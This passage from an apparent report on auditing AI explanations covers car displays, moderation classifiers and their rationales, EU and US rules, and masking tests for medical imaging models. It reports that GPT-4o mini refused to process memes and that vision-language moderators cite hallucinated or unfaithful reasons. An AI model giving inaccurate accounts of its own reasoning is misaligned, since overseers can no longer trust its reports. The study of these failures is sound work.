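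Many production cars show the driver a drawing of nearby vehicles and lanes. Whether the drawing matches the planner's input depends on the software. In a modular system, one component produces a list of objects and another plans a path from it. If the screen draws the same list, it shows what the planner received, but not which objects affected its decision.

An end-to-end network turns camera images into a path without necessarily using such a list, and what its screen shows may come from a separate output. Some research models already produce their written reasoning as a separate output. Manalu and colleagues excluded one, OmniDrive, because its path planner doesn't receive that reasoning. If a screen were connected the same way, a cyclist could appear in the drawing without affecting the path, or be missing from the drawing while the car steers around them.

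The research doesn't establish which arrangement any particular manufacturer uses. An auditor should ask for a written answer that names the software version and states whether the planner receives the objects shown on the screen, and whether it receives any that the screen leaves out. The manufacturer can then support its answer with a simulator test that deletes a cyclist from the object list but leaves the camera images unchanged. If the cyclist disappears from the screen but the car still steers around them as before, the screen isn't showing what the planner uses.

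## Judging explanations from content moderation systems

Moderation models decide whether a picture shows nudity or violence, whether a meme is hateful and whether a photograph is synthetic. For many of these decisions, nobody can say which region a correct explanation map should highlight, whereas people can usually agree on where the tumour is in a scan or where the pedestrian is in a street scene.

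Sometimes people disagree about the label itself. The Guardian's *‘There Is No Standard’* (2023) quotes the researcher Abeba Birhane as saying that "raciness", or sexual suggestiveness, has no single uncontested definition. Instagram allows male nipples but requires women to cover theirs, so the same patch of skin can be acceptable in one photograph and forbidden in another.

Hateful memes add another difficulty, because the insult may come from the combination of picture and caption. Selvanayagam and Kurti (2025), in *Is GPT-4o mini Blinded by its Own Safety Filters?*, give the example of "love the way you smell today" over a picture of a skunk. A map could reasonably highlight the skunk, the word "smell" or both. Hee, Chong and Lee (2023), in *Decoding the Underlying Meaning of Multimodal Hateful Memes*, found that no hateful-meme dataset contained correct explanations to compare with,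 so they created a dataset that did. Its annotations are written reasons, which don't specify which parts of a meme a map should highlight.

Whether a photograph is synthetic is at least a matter of fact, but an image generator can leave traces across the whole frame, just as a scanner's contrast affects a whole X-ray.

Helbling, Palaskar and colleagues (*SafetyPairs*, 2025) come closest to providing a target region. They took images that broke a written policy and used editing software to change only the offending feature, such as blood or a weapon. The edited area is a reasonable target for a map under that policy. They made 1,510 pairs, and none of the vision-language models they tested classified more than 76% of the images correctly. The most common error was to call both images in a pair safe. If a model gives the same answer with and without the weapon, a map that highlights the weapon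 is poor evidence that the model used it to decide.

### Changing the caption, then the image

*The Hateful Memes Challenge* (2020) introduced a Facebook dataset of about 10,000 memes that supports a similar test. It pairs hateful memes with harmless versions that have a different image or caption. A model that uses only the caption will still flag the harmless version when only the image has changed.

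Here are invented scores for two models on the skunk meme, where 1 means certainly hateful:

| Version | Model that relies on text | Model that combines both |
|---|---|---|
| Skunk, original caption | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Skunk, harmless caption | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Roses, original caption | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| Roses, harmless caption | 0.10 | 0.10 |

For the first model, changing the caption lowers the score by 0.70 and changing the image lowers it by 0.05. With a threshold of 0.5, the model would flag a compliment over a picture of roses.

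Now suppose a gradient map gives each of the six words a score of 0.5 and each of 100 image regions 0.07. The words add up to 3 and the regions to 7, so the image gets 70% of the attribution. SHAP, with the image and the caption as its two parts and the harmless versions as its baseline, gives

caption = ½ × [(0.90 − 0.20) + (0.85 − 0.10)] = 0.725

image = ½ × [(0.90 − 0.85) + (0.20 − 0.10)] = 0.075

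The caption now gets 91% of the credit. An auditor who saw only the gradient total would conclude that the model mostly uses the picture, although replacing the picture barely changes the score. For the second model, SHAP splits the credit equally between the picture and the caption, and replacing either one lowers the score by 0.80.

People need to agree that the replacement memes are harmless, or a high score may be correct. The new captions should also match the old ones in style. According to *Detecting Hate Speech in Multi-modal Memes* (2020), most of the harmless captions in the Facebook data describe the picture, so a model could pass by recognising plain descriptions. *Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost* (2026) uses tighter controls. Its 57 text pairs differ in exactly one word, and its 60 image pairs are identical outside the edited region.

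Leaving out one of the comparisons can make the result ambiguous. After GPT-4o mini refused to process 144 memes, Selvanayagam and Kurti sent it each image without the caption. It refused 72 of them again, which suggests that those images were enough to trigger a refusal. They attributed the other 72 refusals to the text, but they didn't send the captions alone, so the combination of image and caption could have triggered some of those refusals.

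### Which part of a meme do the models use?

Published studies conflict on this much as the two maps in the example do. *On Explaining Multimodal Hateful Meme Detection Models* (Hee, Lee and Chong, 2022) added up normalised gradients over 500 memes from the Facebook dataset. For the VisualBERT model, the total was 7.7 for the image and 3.0 for the text, and the paper concluded that the image contributed more.

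The researchers acknowledge that the model receives 100 image regions but only about 14 words per meme. This imbalance could explain the whole difference. If they scaled each set of gradients to length 1, as their description seems to suggest, 14 equal scores would add up to √14, or about 3.7, and 100 would add up to 10. The image would then get the higher total even if the model made little use of it.

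Aggarwal, Mehrabanian and colleagues (2024), in *Text or Image?*, used Shapley values, the basis of SHAP, and attributed 83% of the contribution to the text. They also took 100 hateful memes of well-known figures and made harmless versions by replacing the person (Anne Frank with Adolf Hitler, for example) or rewriting the caption. The table shows macro F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines missed cases and false alarms and weights the two classes equally.

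| Training data | Changed image | Changed caption |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook memes | 0.43 | 0.75 |
| Misogynous memes (MAMI) | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| Covid-19 and US election memes | 0.42 | 0.45 |

The model trained on Facebook memes handled changed captions far better than changed images. The other two did badly on both, so their results are harder to interpret. All three combine text and image features only at the end, and newer models may behave differently. Still, the substitutions are better evidence than the gradient totals, and another result is consistent with them. On memes from unfamiliar sources, a text-only classifier averaged 0.51, while the three meme classifiers averaged 0.47 to 0.55.

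A content moderation system can be right to rely on a meme's text. The survey *Detecting and Understanding Harmful Memes* (2022) notes that the kind of imagery in sexist memes also appears in harmless ones, so most of the relevant information may be in the words.

A moderation model makes a mistake if a single word is enough for it to flag a post. Hee and colleagues describe a meme with a picture of a woman and the caption "I ordered a dishwasher and they sent me a sandwich maker". The dataset's label is "not hateful", but VisualBERT flagged the meme, and Integrated Gradients highlighted "dishwasher" and "sandwich". Many people would call the joke sexist, so it's debatable whether the model was wrong. The model also flagged a remark about goat meat being popular in Islamic countries, apparently because of the word "Islamic". Hee and colleagues inferred both biases from the Integrated Gradients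 maps and the model's attention weights. Replacing "Islamic" with "Mediterranean" and comparing the scores would have tested the second bias directly.

Bhaskar, Rizwan and colleagues (2026), in *FBHM*, built a dataset for such comparisons from 500 meme templates, each in ten versions that differ only in the group they target, such as women, Muslims or immigrants. Models trained on the Facebook or misogyny data dropped to almost random performance on it. Bhaskar and colleagues take this as proof that the models had learned shortcuts specific to those datasets. Unfamiliar meme formats could also explain part of the drop, so the change in score between versions of the same template is more useful to an auditor.

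### Photographs of women

In the Guardian's investigation, two journalists ran hundreds of photographs through image-moderation tools that Google, Microsoft and Amazon sell to other businesses. Microsoft's tool scored a photograph of two women in underwear 96% for raciness and a comparable photograph of two men 14%. It also rated a US National Cancer Institute picture demonstrating a breast examination as sexually explicit, with 82% confidence.

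The two underwear photographs differ in many ways besides gender, so one of the journalists, Gianluca Mauro, tried a more controlled test. Microsoft's tool scored Mauro below 22% in long trousers with a bare chest, 97% with a bra on, and 99% with the bra held alongside, so the bra raised the score even when nobody was wearing it.

The investigation didn't use attribution maps. A map of the women's photograph might well have highlighted their underwear, and a reviewer would probably have accepted that as sensible for a nudity filter. The problem appears only when someone compares the photograph's score with the score of a similar photograph of men.

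The bra test doesn't show how much of the gap between women and men comes from clothing. The journalists would have needed photographs of women and men in the same clothes and poses to measure that. The article also gives no overall error rates, and Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer said that initial results did not suggest more false positives for women.

The labels may be part of the cause. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher, suspects that the people who labelled the training photographs saw exercise as fitness in men and as racy in women. If a model learned this distinction, its judgement would be biased, but the map explaining that judgement could still be faithful.

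### Synthetic images and faces

Detectors of synthetic images are known to rely on a wrong cue, how the file was saved. In *Fake or JPEG?*, Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues (2024) studied GenImage, a large dataset in which the real photographs are JPEG files, which lose some detail when compressed, and the generated images are uncompressed. When the researchers compressed the generated images, detectors trained on GenImage often mistook them for real ones.

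That alone doesn't prove that the detectors relied on compression, because compressing an image could also erase the generator's traces. The researchers therefore repeated the test on genuine, uncompressed photographs of faces, which contain no such traces. One detector classified 80.5% of them as real. After light compression the figure rose to 94.8%, and after heavy compression to 100%.

Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining AI-Image Detection*, found the same cue in their own detector of AI-generated photographs in online shopping reviews. The detector's area under the precision-recall curve was 0.9999, compared with about 0.09 for random guessing. It fell to 0.7254 when they saved the synthetic test images in the same format as the real photographs.

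They first tried re-saving only the synthetic training images in that format. The retrained detector caught only 24.7% of synthetic images in their original format, because it had learned to recognise the re-saving. Saving both classes the same way worked much better, but 33% of images still crossed the decision threshold under at least one of eight ways of saving them.

They also tested 17 kinds of map by blurring the highlighted regions and measuring the change in the detector's output. For the first repaired detector, which called almost every locally edited photograph real, no map beat random colouring. For the final detector, 12 kinds beat random colouring on edited photographs and 8 on fully synthetic ones, but no version of Grad-CAM beat it on either.

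Judging the maps by where the colour fell would have been misleading. An edge detector, which doesn't use the model, had its highest value inside the edited area in 65% of the photographs. Occlusion, the best of the mapping methods that gave usable maps for all the photographs, did so in 60.5%.

Kuturin and colleagues left out photographs with faces, which are the main concern with deepfakes. *A Hybrid Deep Learning and Forensic Approach for Robust Deepfake Detection* (2025) presents Grad-CAM maps that highlight the mouth and eyes as a reason to trust its detector. *Attack-Aware Deepfake Detection under Counter-Forensic Manipulations* (2025) scores its maps using the face as the approximate target region. But if a face fills 60% of a cropped image, an evenly coloured map already puts 60% of its total on the face.

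Compression can separate real from fake faces too. In a face dataset examined in *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026), all the real images share one set of JPEG compression settings and all the synthetic ones share another, so software could sort them perfectly without reading the pixels. Nobody has shown that the two detectors with face maps relied on compression, but their maps can't rule it out. Running the detectors on real and fake faces re-saved with identical settings would test whether they did.

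Maps have sometimes highlighted areas outside the face. For *Deepfake Videos in the Wild* (2021), three annotators recorded which parts of each image were highlighted in maps for the detector CapsuleForensics. The results suggested that certain background features would make the detector about 4.6 times as likely to call a fake face real. This figure comes from an association in the maps, so putting the same face on different backgrounds would test the effect more directly.

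### Moderators that write their own reasons

Some newer moderation models are vision-language models that write a reason along with the verdict. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Rationales Hallucinate*, tested several ways of producing such reasons on four meme datasets. They split each reason into simple visual claims, such as "a woman is holding a plate", and used an automatic checker to see whether the image supported each one. A reason with six supported claims out of eight scored 75%.

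More accurate verdicts didn't reliably come with better-supported explanations. On the misogynous memes, letting a Qwen model zoom in on parts of the image raised its accuracy from 69.3% to 82.8%, but the share of its claims that were supported fell from 80.6% to 74.1%. Even when their visual claims were correct, the models sometimes misjudged what was harmful, more often by finding harm that wasn't there than by missing it.

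An auditor who counts only correct verdicts will miss faulty explanations. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chowdhury, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) gives examples from older models. LLaVA correctly flagged a misogynous meme but quoted a phrase that wasn't in it. GPT-4o mini correctly flagged a racist meme but cited its harmless template as the problem and ignored the hateful words.

A reason can also be accurate without being faithful to how the model reached its verdict. A model might correctly cite a woman in a kitchen as its reason when the word "dishwasher" alone decided the verdict. *Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing for Faithfulness in Vision-Language Model Explanations* (Ding, Vasa and Ramadwar, 2025) proposes editing the image to change whatever the reason mentions and checking whether the answer changes. The study found substantial gaps in faithfulness across 120 general image questions,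 none about moderation.

*I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim, 2026) tested whether ten models' accounts of how much they depended on text and images were accurate. When the task was to name a film's genres from its plot summary and poster, the models' accounts implied that the answer depended on having both inputs in 14.3% of cases. When the researchers removed each input in turn, they found that it did in 38%. Hateful memes often depend on the combination of text and image, so a moderation model's explanation that it relied on the caption needs the same check.

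A moderation model's stated reason may not affect its verdict. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (2026) suggests that some models' verdicts are fixed before they write their reasoning, which only restates the verdict. In its experiments, a small classifier that wrote no reasoning was about as accurate as a much larger model that did.

### What is known about platforms' own systems

Most of these findings come from research classifiers. The Guardian tested commercial products, but it couldn't establish which platforms use them or with what thresholds. Its journalists posted the two underwear photographs on LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns. The women's photograph got 8 views in an hour and the men's got 655. A moderation model may have limited the reach of the women's photograph, but with so few posts, the difference could also come from other effects of LinkedIn's feed algorithm. LinkedIn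 said it combines automated techniques with expert reviews and reports from members, and Meta declined to comment.

None of the works discussed here reports a paired test of a platform's own moderation model or shows an attribution map from one. An outsider can post matched images many times in random order and compare their reach, but reach also depends on the audience and the ranking software. An auditor with access to the platform, perhaps under the EU's Digital Services Act, should ask for the moderation model's score for each image in a pair and the threshold the platform applies.

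## What regulators ask for and what a map can prove

None of the laws or official guidance covered here requires an attribution map. EU law mostly requires developers to make a system's output interpretable, or requires the organisation that took a decision to explain it, and a map could count towards either duty. US device rules and vehicle approval rules mainly require measured performance, so a map is only supplementary there. Because companies can submit maps under almost any of these rules, the auditor has to work out which duty, if any, a map fulfils.

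### Interpreting outputs under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 places its strictest design duties on systems it classes as high-risk. Its transparency rule, *Article 13*, requires these systems to be designed so that deployers (the organisations using them, such as hospitals) can interpret their output and use it appropriately. The instructions for use must state the system's accuracy and any foreseeable circumstances that could affect it. They must also describe the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output, but only "where applicable". The article doesn't mention maps or any other explanation method.

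*Transparency and Provision of Information*, aai-institute's engineering guide to the Act, treats explainability techniques as a direct source of this information. A map could well qualify, but Article 13 also requires the instructions to be correct. If they say a heat map shows what the model relied on, but the map looks the same after someone randomises the model's weights, that description is false. "Areas with a high Grad-CAM score" would be accurate but much less informative to a radiologist.

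If a model relies on a spurious cue, the regulatory wording about foreseeable circumstances matters more than the wording about explanations. The pneumonia model that Zech and colleagues tested, for example, performed worse at hospitals outside its training data. The instructions for such a model must include a warning about this drop, with figures from external validation.

The European Commission's *Article 14*, on human oversight, says developers must enable the people who oversee a system to understand its limits, notice malfunctions and override it. The article mentions interpretation tools once, as an example of what overseers might take into account when interpreting the output. The same list includes helping overseers stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

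A heat map might help people interpret a system's output but also make automation bias worse. In the trials with clinicians, explanations often failed to stop people from following wrong predictions. A warning in the training material might satisfy the requirement on automation bias, which is only to keep people aware of it, but people who are aware of it don't necessarily catch more errors.

Two of the Act's annexes give a notified body grounds to examine far more than the heat maps a developer submits. Annex IV requires the developer's technical file to assess the measures that help deployers interpret the output. If the developer lists a heat map as one of them, the notified body can reasonably ask for the randomisation and planted-cue tests behind it. Parts of Annex VII, which also apply to medical devices, give the notified body full access to the training and test data. It can run its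 own tests if the developer's are unsatisfactory, and can ask for the trained model once other means have proved insufficient.

### Which systems the Act reaches, and when

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed the Act's dates in July 2026 because the technical standards and national authorities were running late. Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses, such as biometrics and hiring, and Annex I lists product laws.

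| System | Articles 13 and 14 | Article 86 (right to an explanation) |
|---|---|---|
| Medical imaging software that needs a notified body | From 2 August 2028 | Only if Annex III also lists the use |
| Most Annex III uses | From 2 December 2027 | From 2 August 2026, with doubts discussed below |
| Type-approved cars | Not directly | No |
| Content moderation | Not an Annex III use | No |

The EU AI Act treats medical devices and cars differently because Annex I lists medical devices in Section A and type-approved motor vehicles in Section B (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Annex I*). Only the classification rule and a few technical articles of the Act apply to Section B products. The European Union expects the sector laws to add requirements matching Articles 8 to 15 "in due course", with no date for cars.

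Under guidance from the EU's Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG, 2025), high-risk medical software includes devices in class IIa and above, which need assessment by a notified body. The guidance excludes most class I devices and devices that a hospital makes for its own use. A hospital could therefore use a fracture detector it built itself without meeting Articles 13 and 14. The guidance is not legally binding. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, it treats transparency as contributing to explainability.

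The duties for medical devices could still shrink. By August 2027 the Commission has to specify where existing product law gives equivalent protection, and it may then limit Articles 9 to 15, which include the transparency and oversight rules.

Older products also get a long grace period. If a company first sells a chest X-ray model in July 2028 and never significantly changes its design, it can keep selling new copies after August without meeting Article 13. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. An auditor should therefore ask when the product first went on sale and what has changed since before citing the Act.

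### What a person can demand after a decision

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people seriously affected by a decision based on a high-risk system the right to ask the deployer for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right covers systems listed in Annex III, except those for critical infrastructure. Annex III leaves out most diagnostic software but includes systems for triaging emergency patients.

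Annex III also lists software that monitors students for cheating in exams. If such a system flags a student on a webcam and the university fails them, it has to explain what part the flag played in the decision. A heat map over the student's hands would not show whether anyone watched the recording or whether the university relied on the flag alone.

It is less clear than the table suggests when this right took effect. A consumer manual from Austria's social ministry, the Sozialministerium (2025), gave 2 August 2026. The later amendments did not postpone Article 86, but they did postpone the rule that classifies systems as high-risk. They also exempt systems already on the market before the new date, unless the design changes significantly. A deployer could argue that nobody can use the right before December 2027, and the affected person could reply that the legislators chose to leave Article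 86 alone. A court may have to decide which reading is correct.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of certain automated decisions. The EU Court of Justice interpreted this right in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), after a mobile operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. The court held that the company must explain, in an understandable form, the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data. Providing only a complex formula or algorithm is not enough. The company could instead tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. If the company claims that the information is a trade secret, it must show the information to the authority or court, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's right to an explanation.

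The word "actually" makes the ruling hard for post-hoc explanations to satisfy. A plausible but unfaithful map doesn't describe the procedure the company applied, and even a faithful map may not answer the question the court suggested. When the toy classifier sees an image with both a lesion and a tag, gradient times input assigns 3 to the lesion and 4 to the tag. Someone who sees this map might think the tag decided the result, but the model still flags the image when either the lesion or the tag is hidden. The person needs to know that removing the tag would not have changed the result, and finding that out takes an intervention test.

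This right applies only to decisions based solely on automated processing, so a diagnosis by a radiologist who uses software would usually fall outside it. In an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the court held that producing a score can itself count as an automated decision if someone else relies heavily on it. A court might extend that reasoning to doctors who nearly always follow a model, but both rulings were about credit.

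### Reasons for removing a post

Under the Digital Services Act, a platform that removes or demotes a post for breaking the law or the platform's rules must give the user a statement of reasons. Article 17 requires the statement to include the facts behind the decision, the rule the post broke, how the post broke it, and whether the platform used automated means. It must be specific enough for the user to challenge the decision. If LinkedIn reduced the reach of an EU user's photograph for being too racy, it would have to tell that user why.

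An attribution map attached to the statement might show which part of the photograph the model responded to, but it wouldn't identify the rule. Comparing the photograph's score with the score for a man in similar clothes would be much more useful in an appeal, but the user can't run that comparison on the platform's model.

Platforms must also publish indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation. Those with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must pay for an independent audit every year, and the auditors are entitled to the data they need. The EU now treats these audits, along with the platforms' own risk assessments, as the starting point for assessing AI systems built into such platforms. The Commission can also require large platforms to explain the design, logic and testing of their algorithms. An auditor could accept maps as part of that explanation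 and still ask for the scores for matched images.

### Medical devices in the United States

In June 2024 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), Health Canada and the UK's medicines regulator published joint principles on transparency for medical devices that use machine learning. The regulators ask developers to communicate a device's intended use, development, performance and, when available, its logic. They define explainability as the degree to which a person can understand an explanation of that logic. Because of thequalifier "when available", a developer can follow the principles even if its device has no usable explanation.

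The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices covers what to include in an application. It focuses mostly on the data, testing with data independent of the training set, and results for different groups of patients. It doesn't require an attribution map for approval. Such guidance is not binding, so a developer can propose another way to meet the legal requirements.

Under the binding rules, showing doctors a map can even put a developer at a disadvantage. The FDA's category for radiology triage software, which alerts doctors to urgent scans, excludes devices that mark or highlight a location in the original image. Software that directs a doctor's attention to part of a scan belongs in a different category, where the developer has to show that it improves how well doctors read scans. The FDA thus treats a displayed mark as a function that needs its own evidence, and it may regard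 a heat map as a detection aid even if the developer calls it "just an explanation."

A good explanation doesn't exempt imaging software from regulation. In 2016 Congress exempted some decision-support software from FDA regulation, provided a health professional can independently review the basis for its recommendations. The exemption doesn't cover software that analyses medical images.

### Vehicle approval

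In Europe, an authority must approve a type of vehicle before the manufacturer can sell it. EU rules for fully automated driving systems, adopted in 2022, require the authority to examine the manufacturer's safety management and test the vehicle in traffic scenarios. UN working groups prepared a similar draft regulation for automated driving, which combines a safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is safe enough) with an audit of the manufacturer, physical tests and monitoring of vehicles in use.

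A manufacturer could include attention maps or written reasons in a safety case. But if it cites maps that highlight pedestrians as evidence that the car stops for them, the argument depends on the maps being faithful. Tests in which the car stops for pedestrians support the same conclusion without that assumption. The maps could still help by suggesting scenarios to test, such as a junction where the map highlights a hedge instead of the traffic light.

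UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, requires cars to carry a data recorder that logs events such as the system switching on or off and asking the driver to take over. After a crash, investigators can use these records to tell who was in control, but not why the network steered as it did. A manufacturer might offer stored explanations to fill that gap, but these would need the same checks as any others. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, so regulators usually have no approval file in which to examine a map before sale.

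### What would make an explanation acceptable

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has the clearest official statement that an explanation must be faithful. In *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Phillips and colleagues set out four principles for NIST:

- the system gives evidence or reasons for its outputs;
- the intended audience can understand them;
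- the explanation correctly reflects the reason for the output or the system's process;
- the system operates only in conditions it was designed for, and when it is confident enough in its output.

NIST calls its third principle explanation accuracy and separates it from the accuracy of the decision. A model can classify a tumour correctly even if the explanation of its decision is wrong. The principles are voluntary and include no test or pass mark. An auditor can cite NIST when asking for a faithful map, but has to look elsewhere for a way to check that it is faithful.

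*FUTURE-AI* (Lekadir and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to a method. In this guideline for AI in healthcare, agreed on by 117 experts from 50 countries, explainability is one of six principles, alongside fairness, universality, traceability, usability and robustness. It recommends that developers establish early whether their tool needs explanations. If it does, they should use computational tests to check whether the explanations are correct, then study how they affect users. They should also look for limits, such as sensitivity to noise or an unjustified rise in confidence. Although the guideline strongly supports explainability, a file that contains only heat maps doesn't meet its recommendations.

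The German Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) is much more doubtful. Its *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in an Adversarial Context* (2025) accepts that explanation methods help researchers make discoveries and companies improve their models, but considers it questionable whether they can be used securely and reliably in assessment procedures and consumer protection. *BSI* (2025), a summary by the technology network Silicon Saxony, names two of the problems: methods disagree with each other, and people can manipulate their results. Bordt and colleagues stressed the same weaknesses for cases where the supplier and the examiner have different interests.

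The BSI's white paper isn't binding, so developers in Germany can still include heat maps in their technical files. It may have influence through technical standards, because the BSI wrote it partly for the experts on the committees that work out how to apply the AI Act in practice. Companies that follow the official EU standards are legally presumed to comply with the Act. If a standard accepted heat maps as proof of interpretability, notified bodies would find it hard to ask for more. Many of the maps described earlier would not meet a standard that required evidence that an explanation is faithful.

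### The dispute over requiring explanations

People who want a legal right to explanations usually focus on the person affected by the decision. The business manual from the Sozialministerium (2025) calls this right a central pillar of responsible AI, because people often need an explanation before they can claim compensation or go to court. *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) says explanations should help people understand a decision, contest it and learn what would have to change for a better result. In medicine, *Explainability for artificial intelligence in healthcare* (Amann and colleagues, 2020) argues that omitting explainability from decision-support systems threatens core ethical values and may harm patients.

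Others want explanations to support oversight. Cornelia Kutterer, a researcher quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, thinks overseers will struggle with a system whose decision process nobody can understand, and adds that the Act may push developers to research the problem further. The Berlin research institute BIFOLD reports on a white paper that presents explanations as a way to evaluate models systematically, for example by checking whether a skin cancer model follows the ABCDE rule, which doctors use to judge a mole by its asymmetry, border, colour, diameter and evolution. An ordinary heat map couldn't settle that, because highlighting the mole doesn't show which of the first four criteria the model used, if any. Assessing evolution requires at least two photographs taken at different times.

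Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) make the best-known case against such requirements in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*. They take a heat map from a pneumonia model and ask what a doctor could learn from it. The hottest area contains a patch of cloudy lung, but also part of the heart's border and a blood vessel. The model could have used any of these, or a texture from the scanner. The doctor has to guess, and will tend to assume the model used whatever the doctor would have used.

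They conclude that current explanation methods can't reassure anyone about an individual prediction. They recommend thorough internal and external validation instead, and caution against requiring explainability for models in clinical use. But they see a role for explanations in troubleshooting and auditing, which is consistent with how DeGrave and colleagues used maps.

Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021) also object in *Beware Explanations From AI in Health Care* that a post-hoc explanation typically comes from a second, simpler model fitted to the first one's outputs, so understanding it doesn't mean understanding the model that made the decision. This describes LIME better than the gradient, which comes from the model itself. Babic and colleagues want regulators to concentrate on safety and effectiveness, with clinical trials where necessary. London (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence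 and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, points out that medicine already works this way, since doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked.

The comparison with drugs is imperfect because an aspirin tablet is the same in every hospital, while an imaging model's input changes with the scanner, the technician and the patients. A successful trial in 2026 may be weak evidence of how the same model will perform after a hospital replaces its equipment. This variation is a stronger reason for repeated validation and monitoring than for heat maps. DeGrave and colleagues also found that external data can share a misleading cue with the training data, so a good external result doesn't prove that a model is sound.

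Much of the disagreement comes from the two sides having different people in mind. Suppose a model is wrong for 50 patients in every 1,000. A regulator can use that figure to decide on approval, but a patient who thinks the model got it wrong learns only that the chance of an error was 5%, and has good reason to ask for more. Ghassemi and colleagues' proposal doesn't give that patient much, but a heat map doesn't help either if it would look the same for a correct prediction. Contestability is a strong reason to tell people which rule, data and human check led to a decision, and what would have changed it, but a weak reason to give them post-hoc maps. Some researchers would avoid the choice by using models built to be interpretable.

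For approval, the evidence favours putting validation first. Nobody has shown that requiring maps makes approved products safer, while external tests have repeatedly exposed failures that were absent from the maps or only faintly visible in them. A regulator that asks for explanations should also ask for evidence that they are faithful, because otherwise the requirement will reward developers for producing attractive pictures.

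### The duties side by side

The third column assumes that the map has passed the earlier checks. Without them, it shows only what the software coloured in.

| Duty | What it asks | What a map can show | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 13 | Deployers can interpret and properly use the output | Areas linked to one output | Accuracy at other sites, known failures, how to read the map |
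| AI Act, Article 14 | People can oversee and override the system | A prompt to look again at an area | Readers' results on wrong predictions |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Little beyond the model's own output | What the deployer did with the output, and who checked it |
| GDPR, right to information | The procedure and principles actually applied | Which inputs may have mattered | Whether different data would have changed the result |
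| Digital Services Act, statement of reasons | Facts, rule broken, use of automation | The part of a post that the model responded to | The rule, and why the post breaks it |
| Digital Services Act, yearly audit | Evidence that the platform meets its duties | Leads for further tests | Error rates and scores for matched posts |
| FDA device review | Safety and effectiveness for the intended use | Possible cues to investigate | Independent tests, results by patient group, reader studies for displayed marks |
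| Vehicle approval | Safe behaviour across traffic scenarios | Scenarios worth testing | Driving tests and data from cars in use |
| NIST, explanation accuracy | The explanation reflects the real reason or process | A proposed reason | Intervention tests that confirm the reason |
| *FUTURE-AI*, explainability | Correct explanations with a known effect on users | The explanation to be evaluated | Tests of correctness, a user study and a list of limits |

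## Testing the model itself and writing the finding

Suppose a model flags an X-ray for pneumothorax, a collapsed lung with air around it, and an attribution map highlights the chest drain. Doctors often treat a pneumothorax by inserting a drain, so a model could learn to recognise the treatment instead of the disease. The auditor can use the map to choose which cue to test, but can't tell from it whether this model has learned to recognise drains instead.

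The strongest case for using maps is that they can reveal features an auditor had not thought to test. An auditor can compare patients with and without drains only after thinking of drains, and a model might use hundreds of other features. Software can compute maps for thousands of images, and maps have led researchers to cues that later tests confirmed, such as the side markers used by COVID-19 detectors. Su-In Lee, who worked on the COVID-19 study, says in the Allen School's *More than skin deep* (2024) that maps are good at finding the regions that contributed most, and that this is enough for many uses. But Lee considers them unsuitable for dermatology, where the relevant colours and textures overlap.

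### Covering part of the image

The simplest test covers the region a doctor would examine and measures how well the model still performs. A second version covers everything else. *Mask of Truth* did both with 93,203 chest X-rays. These are the results for effusion (fluid around the lungs), for a model trained on complete images:

| What the test images showed | AUC |
|---|---|
| Everything except the lungs, cut along their outline | 0.86 |
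| Only the lungs, cut along their outline | 0.47 |
| Only a rectangle around the lungs | 0.91 |

The model did much better without the lungs than with the lungs alone, but the last row weakens this as evidence against the model. Fluid collects between the lung and the chest wall, so a cut along the lung's outline may remove some of it. The rectangle restores any lost fluid, but also includes the heart and anything else nearby. A pair of lungs on a black background is also unlike anything the model saw in training, which could lower its score for reasons unrelated to cues.

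The researchers also trained new models on each kind of masked image, which removes the problem of unfamiliar inputs. For effusion, every model scored between 0.85 and 0.93 on images masked in the same way, even with the whole rectangle covered. In a sample of the images with covered lungs, a radiology resident found only 2 of the 35 instances of disease, one of them an enlarged heart that was still visible. The rest of the image therefore contains information about the diagnosis that this doctor couldn't use. But retraining shows only that the information is available, and the original model may not use it.

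The study's glaucoma models seemed to pass the masking test for the wrong reason. Doctors look for glaucoma in the optic disc, at the back of the eye. Models trained and tested without the disc had an AUC of 0.58, and those given only the disc had an AUC of 0.78, as one would hope. But when the researchers enlarged the visible area for one class only, the disc-only model's AUC rose to 1.0. The model was apparently responding to the size of the disc, which is not a sign of glaucoma on its own.

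An auditor should try more than one mask shape, fill the masked area with realistic tissue, and cover a patch of the same size elsewhere as a control.

### Generating images that change the answer

A colour cast affects the whole image, so it can't be masked out. *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, by DeGrave, Cai and colleagues, used image generators to audit five skin cancer classifiers for cues like this. Two were smartphone apps for consumers, and a third was an early version of a product later approved in Europe. The journal version, *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI* (2023), describes the same approach.

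1. The team trained a generator alongside each classifier. From a photograph of a mole, it produced two similar, realistic images, one that the classifier called benign and one that it called malignant.
2. The team discarded pairs that failed to get the intended answers or contained visible flaws.
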